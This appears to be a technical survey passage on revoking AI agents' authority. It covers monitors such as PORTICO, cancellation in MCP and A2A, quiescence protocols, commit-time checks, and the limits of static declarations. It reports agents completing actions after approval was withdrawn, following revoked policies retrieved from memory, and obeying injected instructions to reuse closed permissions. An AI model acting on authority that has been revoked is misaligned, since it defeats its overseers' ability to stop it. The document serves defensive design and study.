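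The researchers also tried the ledger with two public systems for agents that change over time, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In both trials, a modified agent restarted and took over, and the ledger refused the old one. The Darwin Gödel Machine trial used one edit the researchers had prepared and did not run the system's full self-modification process.

The protection covers only actions that pass through the ledger's checks. Each of those actions needs a current answer from the ledger, so the design depends on a central service just as a lookup at each use does. The prototype also doesn't authenticate callers, and a real deployment would have to add a way to verify which generation a process is. Because each generation can have only one parent, the design can't represent the documentation agent, which has grants from both the maintenance agent and the release agent. *VERA* can represent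 it, but has no transaction for replacing one version of an agent with another.

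## Withdrawing tools and remembered permissions during a session

Administrators revoke an agent's authority when something has gone wrong, but some permissions should also end during ordinary work. Suppose the maintenance agent needs to write to the database only in the third step of a ten-step task. A developer will often grant write access for the whole task, because that is easier than tracking which step the agent has reached. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the title phrase for a temporary permission that an agent can still use after the reason for it has ended. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, warns that an agent can hold a permission long after the user's consent has lapsed, usually with no mechanism to detect this.

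Agents may use a leftover tool even when they don't need it. In the simulated tasks of *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), agents built on many mainstream models often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have done the job.

### Telling the model that a permission has ended

One easy remedy is to add each tool's privilege level to the description the model reads. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), this cut unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to half, but the paper presents it as a complement to enforcement rather than a substitute.

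A second paper by the same author as *Lingering Authority* shows why. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gave five models 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a record. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table counts the runs in which it completed the task without authority:

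| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider blocked some requests. The notice worked very well for the three stronger models, while the status tool helped only when an agent used it. GPT-5.6 checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12.

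Even a model that follows every notice can act too late. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice occurred because it had sent the write together with the preparatory step, before the notice could arrive. In another test, Santos-Grueiro used LangChain, a framework for building agents, whose approval feature does not recheck an approval when the tool runs. The owner changed the relevant facts after the agent had requested a write, and the model had no turn to react. LangChain carried out all 28 of these writes, but the software refused all 28 in matching runs with a check just before execution.

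### How PORTICO ends a permission with its step

*Lingering Authority* describes PORTICO, a monitor that sits between a coding agent and its tools. In the main example, the agent has to add an optional time limit to a program's API file and carry it over to the serialization file, which converts data for storage or sending.

Before the agent starts, someone writes a task contract. It lists the permissions the agent has from the beginning, the extra ones it may request, the events that end them, and what is always forbidden. Here the agent starts with access to the API file and its test. It may request the serialization file, but it may never read some packaging notes, even though they look relevant.

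When the agent reaches the second file, it sends the monitor a request. The request can only select a rule already in the contract, and the agent's explanation of why it wants the file does not affect the decision. If a rule matches, the monitor creates a grant and issues a handle, a reference such as "g0001:r1" that the agent must present to use the file. The handle works only for this task, this file and the permitted kinds of action, and only during a numbered period called an epoch. The handle appears in the agent's tool list on the next turn.

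The step closes when the monitor receives a trusted event. A test that the monitor launched may pass, the workflow software may report that the step is over, or a person may revoke the grant. The agent can't close the step by writing that it is complete. After the step closes, the monitor removes the handle from the tool list before it processes the agent's next request. The file's name is still in the conversation, and the agent may try the old handle again, but the monitor refuses the call because the handle's epoch has closed. The agent can regain access only through a new grant, which requires a new trusted event such as human approval.

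Other events could trigger the same withdrawal. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a monitor that removes a fixed set of tools once the agent has read untrusted content, because the content may contain malicious instructions.

PORTICO's monitor both issues the handles and checks them, so it doesn't have to notify another machine of a revocation. But a call that the monitor has already allowed can still finish after closure. The test system avoided this by handling one request at a time. In a system that runs calls in parallel, the monitor would have to check the handle again immediately before each effect.

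### What the comparison measured

Santos-Grueiro isolated the value of closing a grant by comparing PORTICO with a system that started with the same permissions and made the same grants at the same turns, but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent then tried to reread a file after its step had closed, PORTICO refused every time and the other system allowed it every time.

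This test is small, and its result follows almost directly from the design, because the comparison system had no way to refuse. It confirms that PORTICO's software follows its own rule, but it doesn't estimate how often agents misuse leftover permissions. Six further cases had the same limitation. In each, a model used a handle once and then received a malicious instruction to reuse it after closure, either to change a file, alter the version-control system or send data over the network. PORTICO blocked the second use in all six cases, while the system without revocation carried it out every time.

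A third system kept showing the agent a broad range of possible actions but checked handles at execution exactly as PORTICO did. It also stopped all six, so refusal at the moment of use was enough to prevent the effects, and removing the handle from the list was an extra measure. The evidence is mixed on whether hiding unavailable actions reduces the number of futile attempts. In one set of 20 runs, PORTICO blocked 67 forbidden attempts and the system with the broad list blocked 84. In another set, PORTICO blocked 48 and the other system blocked 39.

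Agents also complete fewer tasks when grants are closed. Across 42 combinations of task and model on real open-source projects, agents completed 31 under PORTICO and all 42 when grants stayed open. Some contracts closed a grant too early or gave no way to reopen it, and some agents didn't ask for a new one. A developer under pressure to finish tasks will be tempted to leave grants open. But denying all extra permissions reduces completion far more. In the main set of controlled coding tasks, agents limited to their initial permissions completed 21%, compared with 87% when they could request more.

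All of PORTICO's guarantees assume that every tool call passes through the monitor, and that the monitor correctly predicts what each call will do. Prediction is hardest for a command shell, where one line can read several files and contact a server. PORTICO denies commands it can't classify or requires explicit approval for them. The monitor also enforces the contract as written, so the agent can access a file that the contract grants by mistake. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write and review.

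### Revoked policies in an agent's memory

PORTICO changes what the agent can do but not what it remembers, so the agent may still believe it has a permission that the monitor has withdrawn. That belief can lead the agent to attempt a call, but it does harm only where no enforcement point refuses the call. Leaving a usable permission in place is a different failure, because the call then succeeds whatever led the agent to make it.

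Suppose the maintenance agent has saved a note that it may write to the repository. If it acts on that note after the noon revocation, the only result is some refused calls. But suppose the agent has also noted that one reviewer is enough to approve a release, and the company now requires two. If the release system accepts any approval from the agent, no other system enforces the new rule, and the agent could follow its old note and approve a release with only one reviewer.

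Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five systems that store such notes for agents. They wrote nine scenarios, each with a revoked policy that allowed a harmful action and a current one that forbade it. In one method, they entered the old policy already marked as revoked or used the system's own update procedure. In the other, they supplied ordinary text in which the new policy contradicted the old one, so the system had to infer the revocation.

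| System | Revocation entered directly | Revocation stated only in text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Kept the old policy with dates of validity, and returned it | Marked the old policy in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| mem0 | Kept the old policy with an expiry date, and withheld it by default | Marked none |
| langmem | Deleted the old policy | Marked none |
| cognee | Deleted the old policy | Marked none |
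| Zep | Offered no way to enter it | Marked the old policy in 6 of 9, but did not show the mark to applications |

When given only text, mem0, langmem and cognee stored both policies without recording which was current. Murshed (2026) finds in *StaleBench* that mem0, Graphiti and langmem each handle replaced facts differently, so a developer can't assume that "updating" a memory means the same thing in all three.

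Shen and colleagues then measured what agents did with the directly entered policies on Graphiti and on mem0 with its default filter switched off. They paired each of the nine scenarios with nine models and asked each agent an ordinary question about the subject. On both systems, retrieval returned the revoked policy and ranked it above its replacement in all 81 pairs. The choice of model does not affect what the store returns, so the 81 pairs amount to nine different retrievals. The researchers attribute the ranking to wording, since old policies tended to be phrased more absolutely than new ones.

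The agents chose the harmful action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1%. The rate ranged from 15% to 60% by model, and the more capable models did not clearly do better. Shen and colleagues gave the models only the text of each policy, without its date or status, and describe this as the usual practice. The models therefore had two contradictory rules and no reliable way to tell which one was in force. For the same reason, an instruction to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%. The test did not measure how the models would have done if they had seen the dates.

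Filtering out revoked records before the agent read them reduced the rate to zero. Moving the current record to the top of the results might not be enough. Murshed tested two ways of managing stored facts that returned the same top result for every question. Without dates, switching between the two methods still changed one model's accuracy by 29.5 percentage points and another's by 65.6, so the records lower in the list affected the answers.

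### A guard at retrieval

A filter can remove only records that carry a visible mark. Shen and colleagues therefore built a guard that checks everything a memory system returns before the agent sees it. The guard first withholds records marked as revoked. It then looks for pairs of records that cover the same subject but contradict each other, for instance by giving different amounts. If timestamps show which record is older, the guard withholds that one. Otherwise it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version inferred which record was newer from the order of the results. On a system without timestamps, that version withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, and the rate of harmful actions rose from 0% to 100%.

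Where marks were visible, the guard withheld every revoked record, 18 on Graphiti and 12 on mem0, and no current ones, as expected, since it read the same marks as the filter. A harder test used policies whose revocation appeared only in text. On mem0, the guard reduced harmful actions to zero, while the filter left 5 in 810 trials with the default setting and 24 with the other. On Zep, the guard withheld only 4 of 14 revoked records, and harmful actions fell from 364 to 315 in 810 trials. On Graphiti and cognee, the results were slightly worse than with no defense. Across all configurations in this test, the guard also withheld 22 of 132 current records. An administrator would do better to choose a memory system that records revocations and exposes them, and use the guard as a backup.

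Filtering the old policy also comes too late if an agent has already acted on it and saved its decision. In a test on Graphiti, the researchers stored such decisions as new records, so the filter did not remove them, and later agents chose the harmful action in 72% to 83% of runs. When Graphiti's own process selected what to keep, it discarded most of the decisions, and the rate was between 7.5% and 12.8%. Cleaning up after a revocation can therefore require finding the decisions an agent based on the old policy, as well as the policy itself.

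In the trials described so far, agents only named the action they would take. The researchers also gave them decoy tools, which recorded each call but did nothing. Agents used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs, and in 8 when a filter removed the revoked policy from memory. With a safeguard at the tool instead, the count stayed at 62. Shen and colleagues conclude that the failure should be contained at retrieval, but their safeguard looked only for dangerous shell commands and never checked whether the agent had permission for the call. An enforcement point that applied the current policy would have refused the dangerous calls in those 62 runs and in the 8 with the filter.

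## Ending work already handed to other systems

In the noon example, the nightly job remains after the administrator has revoked the maintenance agent's token and the agent's process has exited. At 02:00 the scheduler puts a message for the job in a queue. A worker program takes the message and writes the summary into the database. The database accepts the write because the worker uses its own credential. The agent used its authority at 11:00, when it scheduled the job, and no program has checked that authority since.

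### What can carry authority onward

Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve or exercise an agent's authority after the agent has stopped. Besides running tasks and open sessions, carriers include:

- **Queued messages.** A queue holds a message until a worker processes it, and may deliver it again if the worker fails.
- **Timers and scheduled jobs.** These create new messages at set times, so emptying the queue removes only the messages that already exist.
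- **Webhooks.** A webhook is an address that one service calls when something happens in another, such as a change to the repository. It can start work months after the agent set it up.
- **Reservations.** A service may hold money, storage or permission for a later step, and another program can then complete that step.
- **Derived tokens.** One example is the documentation agent's own credential.

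How easily a service can stop a task depends on how far along the task is. The service can usually discard a task that an agent has only proposed. Once the service accepts the task, a message for it may stay in a queue even after a restart. A running task may have obtained credentials for helpers, and a task that is almost finished may complete its last write before the cancellation arrives.

Administrators often rely on three signs that an agent has stopped, and each covers only some of these carriers:

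| Sign | What it establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation reply | The service received the request and may have tried to cancel the task | The task itself, its helpers and messages it has sent |
| Process exit | One process has ended | Remote tasks, queues, timers and webhooks |
| Token revocation | The issuer no longer honors that token | Derived tokens, cached approvals and accepted jobs |

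Agent frameworks have stop commands of their own, but *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that these do not halt all the work in progress.

### What MCP and A2A promise about cancellation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, treats a request that the client is waiting on differently from a long-running task. In the first case, MCP's draft documentation makes cancellation optional, and the client asks for it by sending a notification. For connections over the web, the July 2026 version of MCP counts closing the response stream as cancellation, but the server would have reported the result on that same stream.

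In Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* draft, the server gives each long-running task an identifier, which the client uses to check progress or request cancellation. The server must acknowledge a cancellation request, but it doesn't have to stop the work. After the acknowledgment, the task may stay in the "working" state, or it may end as "completed" if the work finished first. The draft doesn't guarantee that the task will ever reach "cancelled".

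The draft also lets the client delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. That suits an app whose user has lost interest in the result, but an administrator investigating an incident should keep the identifier and continue checking the task until it reaches a final state. Even then, a status of "failed" may mean only that the record expired, because a server may mark a task that way once its time to live has passed. And if a server cancels a task that has already written three of five database rows, those three rows remain.

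The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project moved tasks out of the core standard and into an optional extension in July 2026, so a client can't assume that every server supports them. The same version removed sessions, and each request is now self-contained. An administrator therefore has no MCP session to close, and a server must check the agent's authority on every request for a revocation to take effect promptly.

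Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard that lets agents give tasks to one another. Zhu and Wang point out that it, too, specifies an attempt to cancel and doesn't guarantee that all the underlying work has stopped. Redpanda's manual page *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, for a commercial product that uses A2A, calls cancellation "cooperative" and notes that the agent may already have finished. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the cancel operation on its service, says a client should expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation. A lack of updates is poor evidence that the work has stopped, because a task that continued without reporting would look the same. The client also can't inspect the other agent to find out, since the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes it a principle that agents need not reveal their plans or tools to each other.

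These guarantees are weak, but a general standard could hardly offer stronger ones, because the remote service may already have sent a payment or an email that it cannot recall by the time a cancellation arrives. An administrator who needs to know that the work has ended must get evidence from the services doing it.

### Proving that no more effects can follow

Zhu and Wang propose a way to collect this evidence, which they call root-scoped quiescence. A root is an original source of authority, here the company's grant to the maintenance agent. Quiescence means that no new effect can rely on that root. The protocol has five steps:

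1. **Retire the current period.** The issuer keeps a permanent ledger in which each root's authority belongs to a numbered period. Suppose the company's grant belongs to period 4. In a single transaction, the issuer retires period 4, moves the counter to 5, and saves a list of the services that the agent's work can reach and a list of the messages already sent under period 4. Zhu and Wang call this transaction the cut. It gives nobody authority under period 5, which would require a new grant.
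2. **Stop new grants.** The issuer refuses to create, enlarge or pass on any authority under period 4. Work that it authorized earlier can still continue.
3. **Place a barrier wherever a service accepts effects.** Once the database has its barrier, it refuses every write that relies on period 4, including the nightly job's. The scheduler also stops starting the job.
4. **Account for all remaining work.** Each service reports what happened to every task, job and message it held under period 4. Each one must have ended, been accepted before the barrier, or moved to an independent grant, as a shared helper's work might.
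5. **Return a verdict.** A verifier compares the reports and decides whether the work has ended, has not ended, or whether it cannot tell.

Some barriers take effect after the cut. Suppose the issuer makes the cut at 12:00:00 and the database installs its barrier at 12:00:08. A write that the database accepts at 12:00:05 still goes through. Afterwards the database must issue a signed receipt that records the write, the authority behind it and the write's position before the barrier. The database can determine that position from its own log, so the protocol never needs to compare two machines' clocks.

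The database can enforce the barrier only if each write includes a record of the grant that authorized it. In the example, the worker logs in with its own credential, so a barrier against period 4 would not block the nightly write. The scheduler would have to store the agent's grant with the job, and the worker would have to pass it to the database. For many existing systems, this would probably be harder than adding the barrier.

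### Two empty queues and a missing message

The fourth step tracks messages separately because the queues at both ends can be empty while a message is still on its way. Suppose the agent asks for an extra run of the summary job just before noon. The scheduler sends the message at 11:59:59. At 12:00:00 the scheduler checks its outgoing queue and the worker's service checks its incoming queue, and both are empty. The message arrives at 12:00:01, and the worker starts the job.

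Comparing the number of messages sent and received doesn't solve this. The scheduler may have sent ten messages and the worker's service received ten, but if one of them arrived twice, another is still missing. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message its own identifier. The sender records the identifier once, and the receiving side later records one final result for it: accepted, refused at the barrier, or expired. The verifier then checks that three sets of identifiers match:

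sent before the cut = listed at the cut = given a final result

If a service accepted the message, it must also account for the job that the message started.

Zhu and Wang borrow their treatment of messages in transit from long-standing research on how to tell when a computation spread over several machines has finished. But authority can remain after all computation has stopped, as when every program is idle at noon while the nightly job waits in the scheduler. A program may also be busy with work that has no connection to the revoked root.

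### The three verdicts

The verifier returns "ended" only if every listed service has installed its barrier and all work and messages are accounted for. It returns "not ended" if it finds an open job, a message still in transit or a write accepted after the barrier, even if other evidence is missing. It returns "cannot tell" if it finds no remaining work but a report is missing or two reports conflict. Elapsed time alone never changes "not ended" or "cannot tell" to "ended", so a script that stops waiting after five minutes and reports success would break this rule.

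Some services can never support a verdict of "ended". If a remote service offers no barrier, no reliable way to ask about its work and no enforced expiry, it can look the same from outside whether or not a write is still waiting, and no verifier can tell which is true. The verdict then stays at "cannot tell", as it does if an outage never ends. The protocol allows this to avoid giving a false assurance.

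The verdict also depends on the list of services being complete. If nobody registered a webhook that the agent created in March, the verifier cannot detect that the webhook's report is missing and may wrongly return "ended". Zhu and Wang explicitly assume complete registration, so an administrator would have to establish it by other means, such as sending all the agent's outgoing calls through one gateway.

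### Testing a late effect

Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 17 cases. In the main comparison, a separate worker process first scheduled an effect. The controller then sent a cancellation, the worker acknowledged it, and only after that did the worker present the effect to a protected service. The order was the same in every run, so the results differed only because of what else the controller had done:

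| Controller's action | Runs | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled the task and made the cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the task, made the cut and installed a barrier | 2 | Refused in both |

In the most informative run, which had a cut but no barrier, the issuer had stopped all new grants under the old period, but the effect needed no new grant. An administrator who disables an agent at the issuer and does nothing else has the same problem.

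The barrier also held in two harder cases. In one, the software restarted after installing the barrier. In the other, a process that had loaded the ledger before the cut tried to act on its outdated copy. The software refused both effects because it reloaded the saved barrier before deciding. In two cases with missing evidence, the verdict was "cannot tell". One case had an effect accepted before the cut and another between the cut and the barrier, and the verdict became "ended" only after both effects had receipts.

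All 17 cases produced the results that Zhu and Wang had registered for them. A separate program they wrote to check the records reached the same results in all 17 cases and rejected 44 records that they had altered to hide an error. But Zhu and Wang also wrote the test suite, and its effects were inert entries in a local file. The software contacted no outside provider, such as a real queue, database or payment service. The tests support the protocol's logic, but they do not show how often commercial services could supply the barriers and receipts it needs. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that MCP and A2A task states, OAuth revocation, and receipts from queues and schedulers each supply only part of the required evidence. An administrator who tried the protocol on ordinary services today would probably often get the result "cannot tell".

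### Checking authority as the write happens

A barrier works because the service checks authority at the moment it accepts an effect. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro proposes such a check for every lasting effect, whether or not anyone has ordered a shutdown. If the database made this check, the nightly write would fail at 02:00 even if the administrator had forgotten about the job, provided that the job referenced the agent's grant and the database had current information about that grant.

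The database has to check the grant and write in one atomic step, so no other change can come between the two. If the check happens earlier, someone may revoke the grant before the write. Suppose the approval service confirms that the grant is valid, the administrator revokes it a tenth of a second later, and the worker then writes to the database. A second check closer to the write would shorten this gap but not remove it.

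Many services already make a different atomic check, refusing a write if the record has changed since the program last read it. This prevents one program from overwriting another's work, but revoking an approval doesn't change the record, so the write still passes the check.

Santos-Grueiro compared these checks in a test with separate services for approvals and support tickets. Five models prepared the same kind of ticket update, and each combination of case and safeguard ran 15 times. When the approval ended before the final check, the record check alone let every update through, while a program that reread both services refused every one. When the approval ended just after the final check, that program let all 15 through. The proposed design refused every update in both cases and accepted every update that had a valid approval. The models had prepared the updates before the approval changed,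 so the results reflect the safeguards, not the models' judgment.

### What the final check has to cover

Finding a valid approval is only part of the check. Under the proposed rule, a single approval must satisfy all of these conditions at the moment of the write:

- the approval is still in force;
- the facts it depended on, such as the version of a record, still hold;
- any earlier steps it required are complete;
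- it covers exactly this action on exactly this target;
- the branch of work making the request has not been cancelled or replaced.

A check that tested each condition separately could combine parts of several approvals into one that nobody gave. In an example from Santos-Grueiro, a manager approves a change to a ticket while the ticket is at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and a second manager approves the change for that version but later withdraws the approval. The check would accept the change because the first approval is still in force and the second names the current version, although no approval in force covers version 8. The proposed software, COMMITGATE, prevents this by requiring all the evidence to name the same approval. If another approval satisfies every condition by itself, the change can still go ahead.

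Agents in real products have taken actions that didn't match their approvals. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories, all since fixed, for the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and for OpenClaw, an agent that runs commands on a user's machines. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments the user had not seen. In the other five, something changed after the approval. In one of these, which closely resembles the nightly job, OpenClaw carried out a queued action after its operator had tightened the policy. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection can't show how common such failures are.

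### When approvals and data have different owners

An atomic check is easiest when one database holds both the approval and the data. If the approval service is a separate system, the database can't lock the approval record while it writes. In that case, COMMITGATE has the approval service check the approval and issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact effect. The database marks the reservation as used in the same step as the write.

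A reservation can outlive the approval behind it. If the administrator revokes the approval just after the service has issued a reservation, the database will still accept the write. Santos-Grueiro proves a limit on the delay:

time from issue to write ≤ τ + 2ε

Here τ is the lifetime of the reservation, and ε is the largest error of either machine's clock. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to 10 milliseconds, the write can happen at most 1.02 seconds after the reservation is issued. Faster revocation would require a way to cancel reservations or to coordinate the two services at each write. The tests of revocation during a reservation's lifetime used only a simulated clock.

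A shorter reservation reduces this delay but may expire before a healthy agent can use it. In one test, 16 workers shared one client program, and almost none finished within 100 milliseconds because the requests waited inside that program. When each worker had its own process, over 95% finished in that time, and over 99% within 300 milliseconds. An operator could therefore keep reservations well under a second in a system like this one, but would have to measure the system's delays first. Compared with a simpler authorizer that used the same reservations, COMMITGATE added less than a millisecond on average to an exchange that took about 50 milliseconds.

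The final check also rejects some harmless work. When 16 workers held reservations to change the same record, only one succeeded each time, because its write moved the record to a new version and made the other 15 reservations obsolete. In another test, the check rejected some agents' writes because someone had changed a ticket field those agents had never read. Checking only the relevant fields would avoid those rejections, but someone has to decide which fields are relevant. If that person leaves one out, the check will accept a write it should reject.

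Agents can often continue after such a refusal if they have another authorized route. Santos-Grueiro gave agents on OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, two software bugs to fix and publish. Partway through, the owner withdrew permission to publish to production, the live version of the software, without telling the agent. In 12 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a system that checked only for conflicting code changes published all 12 fixes. In 12 matching runs with the final permission check, it published none to production, and in 11 of them the agent then published to a separate test site, as its instructions allowed. The code passed its tests in every run, including those in which the agent had no permission to publish it, so the test results did not show that permission was missing.

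### Effects that revocation cannot undo

Neither a barrier nor a check at the write undoes an effect that a service has already committed (made final). If the agent deleted a database table at 11:58, revoking its authority at noon doesn't restore the table. A write that the database accepts after the cut but before its barrier also remains in place, though the administrator can at least use Zhu and Wang's receipts to list and inspect those late writes.

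Reversing an effect is a new action, so someone has to authorize a person or another agent to do it, for example by restoring a database table from a backup or asking for a refund. The revoked agent can't do it, and after an incident the administrator probably wouldn't want it to. The reversal can fail, and it may come too late if other programs have already used the bad data. Some effects can't be reversed, such as a customer having read an email.

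## Why a file cannot show that revocation works

Before a company connects an agent to its systems, someone usually has to establish that administrators will be able to revoke the agent's authority. Most of the evidence at that stage is documents, such as a vendor's configuration file or a published policy. A static declaration is a file or document, fixed in advance, that describes how a system will behave when someone revokes authority. One example is Google's message that a deleted key can no longer be used, which Leon's measurements contradicted. One wrong message doesn't discredit every declaration, so the common formats should be checked for what they contain and what would follow if their contents were true.

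### What the declarations contain

An OAuth issuer can publish a metadata file so that other programs can find its addresses. *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Metadata* (Jones, Sakimura and Bradley, 2018) defines the format. The file may include a "revocation_endpoint" field with the web address for revocation requests, and two more fields for the ways a client can authenticate there. The standard defines no field for how long revocation takes, which tokens it covers or which gateways will receive notice of it. All the revocation fields are optional, and the standard's sample file omits them.

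If the file is true and authentic, the issuer accepts revocation requests at that address. Issuers handle these requests differently. Connect2id's *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint*, the manual for a commercial issuer, describes a server that voids the submitted token and every other token the client holds for the same user. AuthHero's *RFC 7009 — OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* marks that product's support for the revocation standard as "Partial", yet the server advertises its endpoint in the same field. Someone comparing the two metadata files would see two web addresses but could not tell that the servers handle revocation differently.

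The code behind such an address can be very short. The sample function in *RFC7009*, from the documentation of the Authlib programming library, marks a token as revoked in the issuer's database and saves the change. It doesn't notify gateways, so those that only check signatures would keep accepting the token. Parecki's draft recommends that issuers' metadata also list an address for revoking all of a user's tokens.

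A2A agents publish a different file, the agent card, which lists an agent's skills, the addresses where it accepts calls and how callers can log in. The agent behind the card is therefore an enforcement point for other agents. The A2A Protocol specification defines no card field for revocation, and its rules for signing cards mention revoked keys only to forbid using them to check signatures. An older list of card fields from Google Cloud has no revocation field either. If the agent uses OAuth, the card gives the address for obtaining tokens and may link to the issuer's metadata, which may list a revocation endpoint. A developer could also declare revocation support as an extension, but whoever defined the extension would determine what that support means.

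Developers can sign agent cards, and an OAuth issuer can sign its metadata. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that a signature protects a card from tampering, but the client must still decide whether to trust the organization that signed it. It also advises developers to advertise only features that their agents support. Developers have to ensure this themselves, because a signature does not make a false entry true. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* describes a working example in which the card is a static file on one site and the agent accepts calls on another, so the card would stay the same if the agent stopped checking tokens properly.

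Some policies also publish a maximum delay. AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026), a draft standard for governing agents, requires each operator to publish the longest that any enforcement point could keep accepting an authority after the command to revoke it. Operators may choose this limit for ordinary revocations, but an emergency stop must take effect within 60 seconds. Operators must also provide a way to verify that a revocation has spread fully.

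This is the most useful of these declarations because it gives a number and defines when the count starts and ends. The 15-minute limit in Singla's draft covers only the registry's list, not the gateways. If an AEGIS operator's figure is true, every gateway refuses the agent within that time, but the operator can publish the figure before anyone has measured it.

The AEGIS draft also has a stricter rule that nobody may use revoked authority for any action not yet committed when it was revoked. A gateway that accepts a new call 20 seconds after an emergency stop meets the 60-second limit but breaks this rule. The draft acknowledges that one node may still permit an agent that another already denies, so a company claiming to follow the draft should specify which rule it means.

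Schrock (2026), in *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts*, proposes a document that someone signs when revoking an authorization. It identifies the authorization and includes a hash of the action it allowed, the revoker's identity, the time and optionally a reason. The recipient can check it offline:

1. Compare the identifier and hash with the authorization it already holds. Checking both prevents someone from using a statement about one action to cancel another with the same identifier.
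2. Check that the revocation time has arrived.
3. Verify the signature with a public key obtained from the revoker in advance. A key included in the statement isn't enough, since anyone could create a key and sign with it.

Schrock's full procedure has nine checks, and the recipient rejects the revocation statement if any of them fails. He calls this failing closed, but rejecting the statement can leave the agent with its access. For example, a gateway that was never given the revoker's key rejects a genuine statement. It may then keep accepting the agent's calls unless it also requires fresh evidence that the authorization is still valid.

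A valid statement proves that the named revoker revoked that authorization. Schrock says it does not prove that every service has seen the revocation. The statement also cannot prove that a service that has seen the revocation refuses the agent. The absence of a statement does not prove that an authorization is still good, because the recipient may not have received one.

### Two deployments with the same file

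Suppose the company in the noon example runs its repository in two regions, each with four gateways. Both regions publish identical files, which list a revocation endpoint and state that every gateway will refuse a revoked token within 60 seconds. All four eastern gateways receive updates, but last week a technician changed a firewall rule in the western region and accidentally cut one gateway off from the issuer. That gateway fails open. The administrator revokes the agent's token in both regions at noon. By 12:01 all the eastern gateways refuse it, but at 12:10 the disconnected western gateway still accepts it.

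Now suppose an auditor had checked the file that morning. The argument that this check can't show whether revocation works has four premises:

1. The two regions publish identical files.
2. The check uses no information except the file.
3. The check gives the same verdict whenever it gets the same file.
4. Revocation works as promised in one region and fails in the other.

The first three premises imply that the check must give both regions the same verdict. By the fourth, "works" is wrong about the west and "fails" is wrong about the east. The auditor could answer "cannot tell", which is correct but doesn't establish that revocation works. A more careful auditor or a more capable AI model would have the same problem, because the file doesn't show how the regions differ. Dropping the third premise and letting the check choose at random doesn't help either, since it would be as likely to pass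 the broken region as the working one.

The fourth premise requires only that an update path can break without changing the file. Liu and colleagues used two policy engines, programs that decide whether to allow a call, and deliberately disabled the update path to the engine that protected files. Both engines kept making decisions, and the services behind them kept running. After the revocation, 112 of the 225 test calls still took effect. They also prove a similar result for records showing that a notice was delivered.

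The file still has some value as evidence. Companies that publish a revocation endpoint may well be more likely to have working revocation than companies that don't. If revocation works in 95 of every 100 deployments with a particular file, an auditor who passes them all is right 95% of the time, but also passes the five broken deployments that the audit was meant to find.

An operator could instead generate the file every minute from gateway reports. The two regions might then publish different files, so the first premise would no longer hold. But the file would not be a static declaration, and its value would depend on what the gateways measured and whether it showed missing reports as failures.

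### A promise that a test can refute

To test the promise, the company first has to state it precisely:

after a revocation at time t, no enforcement point accepts a call on that authority later than t + Δ

Here Δ is the longest revocation window the company allows. With a Δ of 60 seconds and a revocation at 12:00:00, one call accepted at 12:01:01 breaks the promise, even if the gateways refuse the next 10,000.

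The company must define the other terms too. It could measure t from the administrator's command or from the issuer's record of it, but only the first includes delays before the issuer acts. "That authority" might mean one token, or it might also include the credentials of agents that received authority from this agent. The promise covers only whether gateways accept calls, so work accepted before the deadline needs a separate limit. A gateway that refuses every agent would satisfy the promise, so the company should also require gateways to keep accepting unrevoked agents.

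Many declarations set no deadline for revocation. They state that it will take effect "eventually", or they mention a propagation delay without giving a number, as OAuth's revocation standard does. Computer scientists distinguish such promises from those with a deadline by separating liveness properties, which mean that something good eventually happens, from safety properties, which mean that something bad never does. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) credits this distinction to a 1977 paper by Leslie Lamport.

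Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later made these ideas exact, as *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) recounts. They treat a system's whole history as an infinite sequence of events, and a property as the set of histories that satisfy it. A tester only ever sees a finite beginning of a history. The definitions are:

- P is a safety property if every history that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P.
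- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies P.

The promise with a deadline is a safety property because once a gateway accepts a call at 12:01:01, no later event can undo the violation.

"Every gateway will eventually stop accepting the agent for good" is a liveness property. If a tester sees a gateway accept a call an hour after the revocation, the vendor can reply that the gateway will stop tomorrow, and nothing the tester has seen rules that out. The same reply works after a week or a year, so no finite test can refute the promise. No finite test can confirm it either, because a gateway that has refused the agent for a year might accept it the next day, perhaps after a technician restores an old backup.

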